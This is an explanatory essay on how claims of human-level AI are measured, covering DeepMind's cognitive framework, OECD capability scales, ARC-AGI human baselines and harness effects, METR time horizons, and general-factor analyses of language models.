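The framework depends on tests that mostly don't exist yet. When Google DeepMind released *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, it announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. Entrants had a month to design tests for the five faculties with the largest gaps in existing tests: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The company planned to announce the results on 1 June 2026. Entrants were to submit tests, not ratings of AI systems, and DeepMind does not appear to have published a full profile of any real system since.

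*Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by the blogger zxsimon, describes Turn Bench, an entry that won the prize for executive functions. In one set of games, the player can gather resources by hand each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. The goal changes partway through, and a good player changes plans. In one game, Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, spent five days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It wrote that committing to the farm had been a critical mistake, but then wrote that it had to finish what it had started and kept building.

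In the other set, the player sends creatures into battle without knowing which types beat which. The model Qwen3-30B found a winning match on its third turn but kept trying its other creatures. By the time it settled on a choice, around turn 13, the game had reversed which types were strong, and the model didn't explore again. Five people also tried these games and found them quite easy.

Five testers are enough to show that the rules make sense, but too few to serve as the human sample in DeepMind's protocol. A system's percentile among five people can only be a multiple of 20, and nobody claims that these five represented adults in general. Turn Bench therefore covers part of the protocol's first stage for one faculty and almost none of the second.

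### The OECD's nine scales

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that also compares people's skills across countries, designed its scheme for policymakers. *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators* (2025) is the result of five years of work by more than 50 experts. Seven of its nine scales cover creativity; vision; problem solving; language; social interaction; critical thinking and metacognition; and memory, learning and knowledge. The other two cover handling objects and robot intelligence.

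The last two scales make the OECD's scheme broader than the AGI Score, whose tests a system without a body can pass. To judge whether machines could take over nursing or bricklaying, a government needs to know whether they can lift and hold things.

Each scale has five levels, the fifth being full human equivalence. Each level has a short description of what systems at that level do accurately and consistently. The OECD rated the AI of November 2024 between levels 2 and 3 across the nine scales. It released the indicators as a beta version and said it would release a full version after collecting feedback and working out a procedure for updates. In the summer of 2026, the OECD still described them as beta on its page.

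The levels are ordinal, so a rating of 3 out of 5 does not mean 60 per cent of human ability. The OECD also orders the levels by what is hard for AI, which can differ from what is hard for people. Folding a crumpled shirt could be near the top of a scale for handling objects, although most twelve-year-olds can do it.

The scales use descriptions instead of test scores, which makes them easy to compare with the requirements of a job. The OECD suggests listing the level that each task in an occupation requires and comparing it with the level AI has reached. If a receptionist's work needed level 4 in social interaction and AI were at level 2, the parts of the job that depend on social interaction would probably stay with a person. The same method could help schools decide which teaching tasks to hand over to AI and which skills students still need to learn.

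### Scales that end at human level

The OECD's scales and the AGI Score both stop at human equivalence. For each ability, the AGI Score measures how much of the human standard a system has reached, with no credit for exceeding it. If full marks for quick arithmetic required 20 correct sums a minute, a bank clerk who managed 20 would get the same score as a computer that managed 20 billion.

The limit on each ability's score already affects published results. GPT-5 has 10 out of 10 for mathematics, so a later model that could prove new theorems would also have 10 out of 10. If developers improved only the abilities in which a system was already at the limit, its total would not change. Once a system reached 100 per cent, it would have the same score as any better successor. Likewise, a woman who could recall every page she had ever read would get the same marks for memory as someone who just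 met the standard.

The limit suits the AGI Score's purpose. Speed can never contribute more than ten points, so a system cannot make up for a missing memory by being a million times faster than a person at sums. The limit becomes a problem only when someone reads 57 per cent as a measure of the system's overall power. Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence separately, in Bostrom's words, and put no number on it. They also define several dangerous kinds of AI, including one that could carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on power grids, and say that some of these could arrive before AGI. A system could therefore far exceed people in an important skill while its AGI Score was well below 100.

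Adding harder tasks would let the scale continue upward, but 100 per cent would then no longer mean human level. Another solution is to mark the human standard partway along a longer scale. DeepMind's illustration does this by plotting scores, which, unlike its percentiles, can go beyond the best person in the sample. This works only if the tasks are hard enough that the best people do not get everything right. The distance from the human marker is also measured in points on those tasks, which may not correspond to any fixed amount of ability.

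### Whether a human test measures the same thing in a machine

A teacher usually gives a child a vocabulary test to predict how well the child will cope with a textbook. Decades of research on people support that inference, but it is much less clear that it holds for a language model.

In one memory test, an examiner reads out a string of digits and the person repeats them. Most adults can repeat about seven. The result indicates how much they can hold in mind, which also affects how well they do mental arithmetic or follow spoken instructions. A language model has the whole string in its context window, so it is more like a person copying the digits from a sheet of paper. GPT-4 got full marks for working memory with text but none for on-the-spot reasoning. That combination would be strange in a person, and it suggests that the memory test did not measure the ability that supports reasoning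 in people.

*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) makes the objection more precise by separating four uses of a score based on CHC theory. People can use a score to describe how a system did on a set of questions, to infer a general capacity, to predict results elsewhere, or to make a decision. Evidence for one use does not automatically support the others. Describing GPT-5's result on a planning test mostly requires accurate marking, but predicting that it can organise a conference requires data from AI systems on how well such tests predict such work.

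The paper also describes research from 2026 that ranked language models by their scores on psychological tests designed for people. The ranking did not match how the models behaved on corresponding tasks, and for sexism and racism the order was reversed. This is a clear reason for caution about using human tests to rank models, but sexism and racism are attitudes, not abilities. A model can describe itself as fair-minded and still behave unfairly, but a test of algebra requires it to solve the equations. Ability tests may therefore transfer better to models than questionnaires do, though this also needs checking.

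Hendrycks and colleagues partly address this by testing narrow abilities one at a time, because a system might get through a broad task by some workaround. They also recommend rewording questions, or using new but similar ones, in case the developers trained the system on the originals. This would expose a model that had memorised the answers, but it would not help with the digits, because a model can copy a new string as easily as an old one.

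Burnell and colleagues instead judge a system only by what it accomplishes, whatever mechanism it uses. By that standard, copying the digits is a legitimate way to keep track of them. But that does not justify calling the result "memory" if the word implies that the system will also remember a conversation next week. Burnell and colleagues list this problem among the sources of uncertainty and ask for several different tasks per faculty, so that one unusual shortcut has less influence. They also expect that some aspects of human cognition will prove irrelevant to machines, and that machines will have abilities missing from the list. Some systems can already perceive distances with lidar, which uses laser light.

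Someone could test the inference directly by measuring an ability such as planning in many AI systems, giving the systems long practical projects, and checking whether the better planners finish more of them. Burnell and colleagues say such studies are still needed, and they would keep testing systems on the actual job before putting them to use. zxsimon doubts that a good result on Turn Bench carries over to other work, and adds that models can do better or worse depending on the wording of the instructions. If Claude Haiku had abandoned its farm after a differently worded prompt, its first result would have been partly due to the prompt's wording.

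## Which people, under which conditions

Changing the wording of a prompt can lift a machine from below human level to above it. So can changing the people it has to match, the time and tools each side gets, or how often the machine has to succeed. Even when testers choose these conditions well, the human results may be unreliable.

### The average person and the pooled group

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2 shows a few coloured grids before and after a hidden rule has changed them, and the solver has to apply the same rule to a new grid. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) report in *ARC-AGI-2* that they tested 407 people in 90-minute sessions, paying each person $115 to $150 for taking part and $5 for every puzzle solved.

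At the launch, ARC Prize (2025), the foundation behind the puzzles, listed human scores of 60 per cent for the average test-taker and 100 per cent for "at least 2 humans". According to ARC Prize, about nine or ten people tried each puzzle, and the 100 per cent means that at least two of them solved it within two attempts. A machine that solves 70 per cent therefore beats the average test-taker but falls short of the pooled group.

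The two human results are easy to reconcile. Suppose ten people try every puzzle and each has a 60 per cent chance of solving any given one. The chance that fewer than two of them succeed is

0.4^10 + 10 × 0.6 × 0.4^9 ≈ 0.002,

so at least two people would solve about 99.8 per cent of the puzzles. A group can come close to a perfect score even if nobody in it could get one alone. In the study, people attempted an average of only 33 of the 1,848 test grids, so the 100 per cent describes the group and not a person.

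The pooled score of 100 per cent also follows from how ARC Prize chose the puzzles, because the foundation dropped any that fewer than two people had solved. Some very hard puzzles probably got through by luck. If only one person in ten can solve a puzzle, there is about a 26 per cent chance that two or more of ten testers will solve it.

If testers pool the people, they could also pool the machines. Ten AI systems that each solve 70 per cent of the puzzles, but fail on different ones, would score much higher together. Comparing one machine with a pooled group is a reasonable way to test whether the machine could replace the group, but not whether it reasons as well as a person.

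Even "the average" can mean several things. The human results for ARC-AGI-2 include these:

| Human result | Score | A machine at 70% is |
|---|---|---|
| Average on the puzzles used to score AI systems | 60% | Above |
| Successful attempts during all testing, including on puzzles later dropped | 62% | Above |
| Successful attempts, after selection | 66% | Above |
| Average of the success rates for each puzzle | 75% | Below |
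| Puzzles that at least two people solved | 100% | Below |

An average over puzzles counts every puzzle equally, whereas an average over attempts gives more weight to the puzzles that more people tried. Suppose two people try an easy puzzle and both solve it, while ten people try a harder one and five solve it. The average of the two success rates is 75 per cent, but 7 of the 12 attempts succeeded, or 58 per cent. Both calculations are valid, but a machine that scored 70 per cent would be below the average over puzzles and above the average over attempts.

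A tester who wants to compare the machine with skilled solvers would have to find them by testing. Speed and accuracy varied considerably, so some people are better at the puzzles, but Chollet and colleagues found no clear link between people's results and their occupation or their experience with programming, mathematics or puzzles.

The human standard for the original ARC-AGI puzzles was even less certain. Two people who tried the private set scored 97 and 98 per cent, but ARC Prize gave 64.2 per cent as the average human score on a public set. In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's model o3 scored 76 per cent, or 88 per cent with much more computing power. Chollet and colleagues say that it surpassed the "nominal human baseline". Both of its scores were above the public-set average but below those of the two people who tried the private set.

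### Time, pay, instructions and tools

ARC Prize's newer test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of simple video games. The player has to work out the rules and even the aim of each game by playing it. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the score for a completed level as

(h / a)²,

where a is the number of actions the machine took and h is the median number among people who completed the level. A cap stops the score for a level from rising far above 100 per cent. A machine that takes twice as many actions as the median person scores 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1 per cent.

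ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's scores in two harnesses. A harness is the software that gives an AI model tools, memory and instructions during a test. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations.

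| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra's best score is 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent in the Provider Adapter, so the choice of harness decides whether it is well short of the human standard or practically at it. The harness also mattered more than the reasoning effort. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at the maximum. It adds that many people, including The Next Web's own reporters, had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. Astra's improvement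 over Sol in that harness, from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, is still large.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why the harness affects scores so much. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old moves, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra show an effect in the same direction.

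*ARC-AGI-3* also describes a harness that researchers at Duke University built around a few of the public games. On a variant of one game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 per cent without the harness and 97.1 per cent with it. On another game, the model scored 0 per cent with or without the harness. The foundation concludes that a hand-built strategy doesn't carry over to unfamiliar games, so a high score may partly measure the intelligence of the people who wrote the harness.

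*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* says that crediting a model with the effects of its harness is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. Burnell and colleagues would still test the whole system, because developers often don't disclose its parts and people will use it as a whole. They say the people it is compared with should then have the same tools.

Keeping a model's earlier reasoning is more like letting a player remember what she was thinking a minute ago than giving her a calculator, which would do part of the work. ARC Prize's human testers could always remember their earlier thinking. The Provider Adapter therefore seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, and the Standard harness for comparing it with other models. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG that let it write and run programs, and Astra built a maze solver for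 one game. That is much closer to using a calculator. The human testers couldn't run code and had no scratch pad, so this result compares a model with tools to people without them.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people and machines received the same opening prompt and list of available actions, and that neither was told this was an ARC test. The limits differed, though. People had one attempt at each game, and were asked to finish after 20 minutes and stopped at 30. ARC Prize instead stops a machine once it has taken five times the human median number of actions on a level. This has little effect on the machine's score, because finishing the level at that point would earn only 4 per cent.

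People often gave up long before their time ran out. Failed attempts lasted a median of 5.9 minutes and successful ones 8.1 minutes. The pay may have encouraged this, because a session lasted 90 minutes and each solved game earned $5. For example, a player who spent 20 more minutes on a hard game with a 30 per cent chance of success would earn $1.50 on average. If she instead spent ten minutes on each of two new games, with a 60 per cent chance of solving each, she would average $6. The foundation excluded people who rushed through the games with little effort, but someone who sensibly moved on would still count as having failed.

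Testers could also equalise cost. ARC Prize paid people about $13 per attempted game before bonuses. The Astra run that scored 99.9 per cent cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each. Astra might do much worse if it had to work within the human budget. However, ARC Prize notes that the fee mostly pays for a person's time, and that the energy a person's brain uses on a game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity.

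### How often the machine has to succeed

A programmer who can check a machine's work may be happy with one that succeeds half the time, but a bank could not let such a machine process payments. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, builds the required success rate into a measure called the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that an AI model completes with 50 per cent success. METR finds it in four steps:

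1. People with relevant expertise do the tasks while METR times them.
2. The model attempts each task repeatedly, around eight times according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a person needs.
4. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. For the 80% horizon, METR reads off the length at which it crosses 80 per cent.

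The curve has the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b),

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a skilled person needs and H is the 50% horizon. The exponent b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success. An imaginary model with a 50% horizon of five hours would then have an 80% horizon of 75 minutes. With a flatter curve, it would have a much shorter one.

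| Success rate required | Horizon if b = 1 | Horizon if b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| 80% | 75 minutes | 19 minutes |
| 90% | 33 minutes | Under 4 minutes |
| 99% | 3 minutes | 2 seconds |

The bottom row extends the curve further than test results could support, but the general effect is real. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that models' gains look much more modest on METR's 80% measure, although the rate of improvement is similar. A headline that gives only the 50% figure can therefore make a model sound much more dependable than it is.

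METR explained in January 2026 that a five-hour horizon means the model can replace five hours of human labour at the stated success rate. People often misread it as meaning that the model can work alone for five hours, but METR said that models usually finish much faster than people when they succeed. The horizon also depends heavily on the type of work. METR noted that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and research. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

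The figures are imprecise even for software. METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR later enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. But METR still warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. A model that completes nearly every task fails too rarely for METR to estimate the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50%.

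METR is also unsure of the human times. In March 2026, it estimated that correcting for errors in them might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30 per cent, though the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 60 per cent. The 80% horizons might rise by about 20 per cent. For the imaginary model with b = 1, the 50% horizon would fall from 5 hours to 3.5 and the 80% horizon would rise from 75 minutes to 90, so the gap would shrink but remain large.

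Skilled people fail at long tasks too, so neither a 50 nor an 80 per cent success rate is a human standard. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* makes this objection and proposes comparing the machine's success rate with people's at every task length. A machine that completes half of a set of eight-hour tasks is above human level if skilled people complete 40 per cent of them under the same conditions, and below it if they complete 90 per cent. The post also notes that METR's times come only from people who succeeded, and that slower people would have taken longer if they had kept going. That would make the published horizons too short for a comparison with average engineers.

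This seems a better way to define human level, but it needs good evidence about why people failed. An engineer who abandons a tedious task may still be able to do it. At work she could also ask a colleague or return to it the next day, so a success rate from one paid session may underestimate her ability.

### How good the human results are

Many benchmarks have no human results. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language model benchmarks, found that 146 papers compared models with people on the task and 305 did not.

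Where human results exist, they often describe quite different people, so a system that reaches "human level" on several benchmarks may have matched a different group on each. *VISTA* (2026), which tests a harness for visual reasoning, uses three benchmarks. The human reference for ARC-AGI-3 is the performance of first-time players from the general public. For AI GameStore, it is the median score among participants recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. For Baby Vision, it is the average accuracy of 16 adults with at least a bachelor's degree, which was 92.3 per cent on the maze and line-tracing questions.

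ARC-AGI-3 has one of the largest human studies of any benchmark, with 486 participants according to the paper, but ARC Prize still had to change its human standard after release. The standard, h in the scoring formula, was originally the number of actions taken by the second-best person on each level. But on at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make the lowest number of actions impossible to match. ARC Prize replaced the second-best person with the median person who completed the level, and raised the cap on scores for single levels.

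Together, the changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point, but the effect on one level can be much larger. If the second-best person needed 10 actions and the median person 20, the same 20-action run by a machine would have scored 25 per cent before the change and 100 per cent after it.

The new standard still leaves out people who failed. At least two people had to complete each game, and only those who completed a level count towards its median. In a forum post, momom2 called the contrast between 100 per cent for humans and under 1 per cent for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers had chosen their measures to produce it. ARC Prize's data for the 25 public games partly support this complaint. Across those games, 145 of 342 human attempts (42 per cent) ended in a complete solution. In one game all ten players finished, but in another only 2 of 14 did, so the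 human standard for that game's last level depends on two people.

OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48 per cent on these games under ARC Prize's formula. That estimate makes OpenAI's models look better, but it is plausible given how many people failed. Astra's scores in the Standard harness range from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent, so some are below the human estimate and some are above it. The comparison is rough because Astra was scored on a private set of harder games, on which people would probably score lower too.

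But the charge of p-hacking goes too far. When ARC Prize released the games, the best AI system scored 0.5 per cent, so people would have been far ahead even with a standard of 48. Another complaint in the post is that the scoring prevents anyone from measuring performance above human level. This is mostly true of the overall score, but ARC Prize reports the number of actions separately. In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used an average of 51.7 per cent fewer actions per level than the human standard.

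ARC Prize tested people in person in San Francisco and did not try to recruit a sample that matched the wider population, which DeepMind's cognitive framework would require. Each game had about ten players, so the results for any single game are very uncertain. If five of ten players complete a game, the share of similar people who could complete it might be anywhere from about 20 to 80 per cent.

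### The least a claim must state

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, covers much of what readers need to know about a human comparison. Under the standard, developers should report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use, and any differences between their test and the machine's. Developers with no human results should explain why. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three companies' model reports from spring 2025 against the standard and found that many details were included inconsistently and a few were missing from all three.

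For any test, a claim of human level should state at least:

- the task, including which version or set of questions
- the people, how many took part, and how the researchers chose them
- the human result used, such as the average, the median of those who succeeded, the best individual or a pooled score
- the time, pay, instructions and tools that people had
- the machine's harness, settings and number of attempts
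- the success rate required of the machine, and how often people achieve it
- the uncertainty in both results

On ARC-AGI-3, for example, a developer could say that GPT-6 Astra, at maximum effort in the Provider Adapter harness, used fewer actions than the human median on 96 per cent of levels. The developer would also have to say that the median covers only people who completed each level, and that fewer than half of the attempts on the public games ended in a complete solution. They would have to add that about ten members of the public tried each game, once each, without tools and for up to 30 minutes.

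## Whether abilities can be combined into one rank

A developer can state every condition of a test and still have shown something about that test only. To call a machine as intelligent as a person, someone has to combine the results of many tests, and the choice of weights decided which of minds A and B ranked higher. One argument for a single scale tries to take that choice out of human hands. It has four steps:

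1. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.
2. A single number, the general factor, therefore summarises much of the difference between people.
3. AI systems show the same pattern.
4. So one number can rank people and AI systems together.

The evidence for the first two steps is strong, and for the third it is fairly good. The fourth does not follow from them.

### The general factor in people

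A correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) reports that people's scores on different mental tests have an average correlation of about 0.45 to 0.50. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed these positive correlations in 1904 and proposed a single general intelligence, which he called g, to explain them.

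Principal component analysis is one way to calculate such a summary. Suppose a graph has a dot for each of 1,000 pupils, with vocabulary along the bottom and arithmetic up the side, and both scores adjusted to have the same spread. The dots form a round cloud if the two abilities are unrelated, and a long, thin one if they rise together. A line along the length of the thin cloud captures most of the difference between pupils. This line is the first principal component, and a pupil's place on it is a weighted sum of her scores. The method works in the same way for twelve tests.

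Researchers report how much of the total spread, or variance, lies along the line. If there are K tests and every pair has the same correlation r, the share is

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K.

If five tests all correlate with one another at 0.5, the first principal component explains 60 per cent of the variance in their scores. With five uncorrelated tests it still explains 20 per cent, so a small share is not evidence of a general factor. Factor analysis, a related method, first sets aside the part of each score that no other test shares. It gives 50 per cent for the tests that correlate at 0.5, so percentages from the two methods are not directly comparable.

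David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute reports in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that, in people, the first component typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance. He adds that different sets of tests yield almost the same factor, and that this factor predicts job performance, education and health.

This doesn't show that people have one underlying ability. Each test might draw on many small abilities, and scores on any two tests would correlate because the tests share some of them. Improving one ability could also improve others. A child who reads well learns more facts, which makes the next book easier. Krakauer therefore distinguishes g as a statistical summary from g as a cause, and the second step of the argument requires only the summary.

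### The general factor in language models

Ilić and Gignac treated language models like people taking a set of tests. In March 2024 they collected results for 3,862 models from a public website, but many were near copies of each other, so their main analysis used 591. The 12 tests covered reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. Models that scored higher on one test tended to score higher on the others, and one factor explained about 66 per cent of the variance. Larger models scored higher on this factor, but the benefit of extra size shrank as models grew. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found a single factor that explained 75 per cent of the variance.

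*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis in which other researchers found a lower average correlation, 0.56, and separate factors for language modelling and reasoning. The number of factors therefore depends partly on which models and tests researchers include.

Krakauer applied principal component analysis to the scores of 19 models on the same five benchmarks, and the first component explained 90 per cent of the variance. He also divided the models by release date, using four benchmarks in general knowledge, school arithmetic, contest mathematics and programming.

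| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer attributes the fall from 92 to 64 per cent to developers specialising, where before they had all followed one recipe of building bigger models on more text. He may be right, but the last period has only four models, too few for the statistical test he used elsewhere. The fall could also come from the benchmarks. If every model gets nearly full marks in school arithmetic, the remaining differences are mostly luck and will correlate only weakly with scores on other tests.

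He also infers that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. When he removed the first component from the five-benchmark results, 7 of the 10 remaining correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. But removing the component makes correlations negative by arithmetic alone. Similarly, if you subtract a pupil's average from each of her marks, the results must add up to zero, so if one is positive, another must be negative. For five equally correlated tests, the average correlation afterwards is always −0.25, close to what he found. The individual pairs are better evidence. Contest mathematics still correlated with advanced science questions (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53), so there may be two narrower abilities under the general one.

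Benchmarks can also correlate highly without any general ability. In a school with pupils aged 5 to 15, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Similarly, newer models are better at nearly everything because developers built them to be. When Krakauer removed the steady trend over time, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 per cent, so improvement over time explains some of the pattern but not most of it.

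Models still have other things in common after the trend is removed. Developers train them on overlapping internet text and try to raise their scores on the same well-known benchmarks. A company with a larger budget can also release a model that beats a smaller model from the same month on every test, in which case the factor would partly measure spending. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* suggests a simpler explanation for its own result, that many benchmarks may measure the same thing under different names.

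### Why two general factors do not make one scale

Suppose both people and machines have a strong general factor. Here are four imaginary test-takers with scores out of 100.

| | Knowledge | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker person | 20 | 60 |
| Stronger person | 40 | 90 |
| Weaker machine | 60 | 10 |
| Stronger machine | 100 | 40 |

The stronger person beats the weaker person on both tests, and the stronger machine beats the weaker machine on both, so one number can correctly rank the members of each group. But the stronger machine knows more than the stronger person and plans worse, so which of them ranks higher again depends on the weights. The general factors cannot determine which ranks higher, because each describes only differences within one group.

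Krakauer gives each model a score on the general factor, from 0 for the weakest of the 19 to 100 for the strongest. GPT-4 gets 58. A person could take the same five benchmarks and get a score, but the weights behind that score would come from differences between machines. Someone would have to show that those weights suit people, and that the tests measure the same abilities in people and machines.

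A general factor also doesn't indicate a level of ability. Ilić and Gignac describe an earlier proposal, by Gignac and a colleague, to define AGI as the tendency of an AI system's abilities to rise together, because general intelligence in people appears at every level of ability. This definition is coherent, but a group of very weak models could meet it, so AGI could no longer name a level that machines might one day reach. In their own study, Ilić and Gignac use the term "artificial general ability" because it remained open whether the models showed intelligence or only the results of a lot of training.

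### A space of minds

The main alternative to ranking minds on a line is to place them in a space with many dimensions. Sloman (1984), in *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*, rejected a single boundary between things with and without minds, and wanted researchers to compare many mental skills and the designs behind them. "Clearly there is not just one sort of mind," he wrote (quoted in Ball, 2022). Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, explains that the space includes animals, extraterrestrials, every kind of AI, and minds that could have evolved but never did. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, treats all minds as software and concludes that there are infinitely many.

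In The Technium's *A Taxonomy of Minds*, the writer Kevin Kelly assumes that every mind gives up ability on some dimensions to gain it on others, so no mind would be best at everything. His list of possible minds includes a very fast human mind, a mind that depends on vast memory, a hive made of smaller minds, and a "guardian angel" that improves its owner's thinking and is useless to anyone else. He presents these as rough notes that may contradict each other. Like Hall's six classes, they mix ability with design, and some assume a ranking, such as the mind that can create a "greater mind".

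Kelly's assumption is most plausible for minds with equal resources. A student with one free evening has to choose between studying French and chemistry, but one with two evenings can study both. GPT-5 outscored GPT-4 on seven of the ten abilities in the AGI Score and did no worse on the other three, so it ranks higher however the abilities are weighted.

The fact that minds differ along many dimensions does not rule out a single ranking either. A map has two dimensions, but every place on it has one altitude. Yudkowsky puts the village idiot close to Einstein on a line, and in a diagram on Read the Sequences he also draws all of humanity as a tiny dot in a space of possible minds. The two pictures are compatible if each mind in that space has a single level of intelligence.

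In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that abilities can't be combined into one rank. They take general intelligence to be the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, and they see no way to sort and weight the countless goals and environments that isn't arbitrary. For any score that one model of intelligence produces, another model that is about as plausible would produce a very different one. Human tasks aren't a neutral standard, since people easily learn to speak but find abstract logic hard, and a dolphin could design a test that every human would fail.

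This objection is strong against giving every mind an exact score, but weaker against particular comparisons. If every reasonable set of weights puts one system above another, the order isn't arbitrary, even though the size of the gap is. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, from If Anyone Builds It, defends the concept in this way, arguing that people are far more general than a chess computer even if nobody can measure by how much.

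### Uneven abilities

Many writers now call AI abilities "jagged", as Hassabis did, and *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) traces the term to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists several forms of this unevenness: a larger model can do worse than a smaller one, more reasoning can lower accuracy, and performance can collapse as problems get harder. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, GPT-6 Astra did worse in the Standard harness with low reasoning effort than with none.

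The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives a simpler case in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. How many does he have? The answer is 190, because the size of the fruit is irrelevant. Researchers at Apple reported in 2025 that every model they tested did substantially worse when problems contained such distractions. Newer models may solve this problem, but Mitchell argues more broadly that having one skill often predicts having similar skills in people but not in AI.

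Models can have uneven abilities even when there is a general factor, which exists because scores on different tests predict each other. Suppose three models score 50, 70 and 90 in contest mathematics, and 10, 20 and 30 in counting the objects in a picture. The correlation is perfect, and one component explains all the variance, yet the best model is excellent at mathematics and poor at counting. A correlation doesn't show this unevenness because it depends only on whether models keep the same order and relative spacing from test to test, not on how high the scores are. Factor studies also use the total score for each benchmark, which hides failures on single questions.

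Researchers have begun to look for causes of uneven ability. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* describes a small network trained on a task with two layers. The first layer requires adding up records on a board. The second requires combining one of those sums with what happened on earlier boards to predict what comes next. Training on the second layer gave the network an uneven grasp of the first, which explained part of its failures. Researchers don't know whether large models fail for the same reason, because they rarely know which intermediate steps a large model has learned.

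*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) suggests that models lack abilities such as metacognition. A student who gets a bad mark can notice the weakness and work harder, so the weakness does less damage. If a model cannot do this, its weakest ability may affect its work more than the same weakness would affect a person's. This is another reason not to assume that abilities should be weighted the same way for machines as for people.

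### What a single index can still predict

An index can be useful even if its weights are arbitrary. A price index depends on which goods statisticians include, but it still helps people judge whether their wages have kept up with prices. When tests correlate strongly, the weights hardly affect the ranking. Suppose five benchmarks all correlate with each other at 0.82, the average across eight benchmarks in Krakauer's data. The total of any two would then correlate at about 0.92 with the total of the other three. A company that wants a generally better language model can therefore use almost any sensible average to choose one.

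The average is less useful for deciding when to rely on the model. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) points out that a model can be very good on average yet hard to use because nobody knows where it will fail. An assistant that handles 95 per cent of invoices correctly saves little time if an accountant has to check them all to find the 5 per cent it got wrong.

An index can even rank people and machines together if it has a definite purpose. An employer could give both a set of tests, record how well each keeps a firm's accounts over a year, and choose the test weights that best predict the results. Those weights would not be arbitrary, but an index for nursing would use different ones and might reverse the order of the same person and machine. This method can therefore produce many useful rankings, but it gives no reason to call one of them the ranking by intelligence.

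### The 2026 dispute over human-level intelligence

In February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, that it does. The philosophy news site Daily Nous quotes much of their case in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* Chen and colleagues use a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but say that humans clearly have general intelligence and a pocket calculator clearly lacks it.

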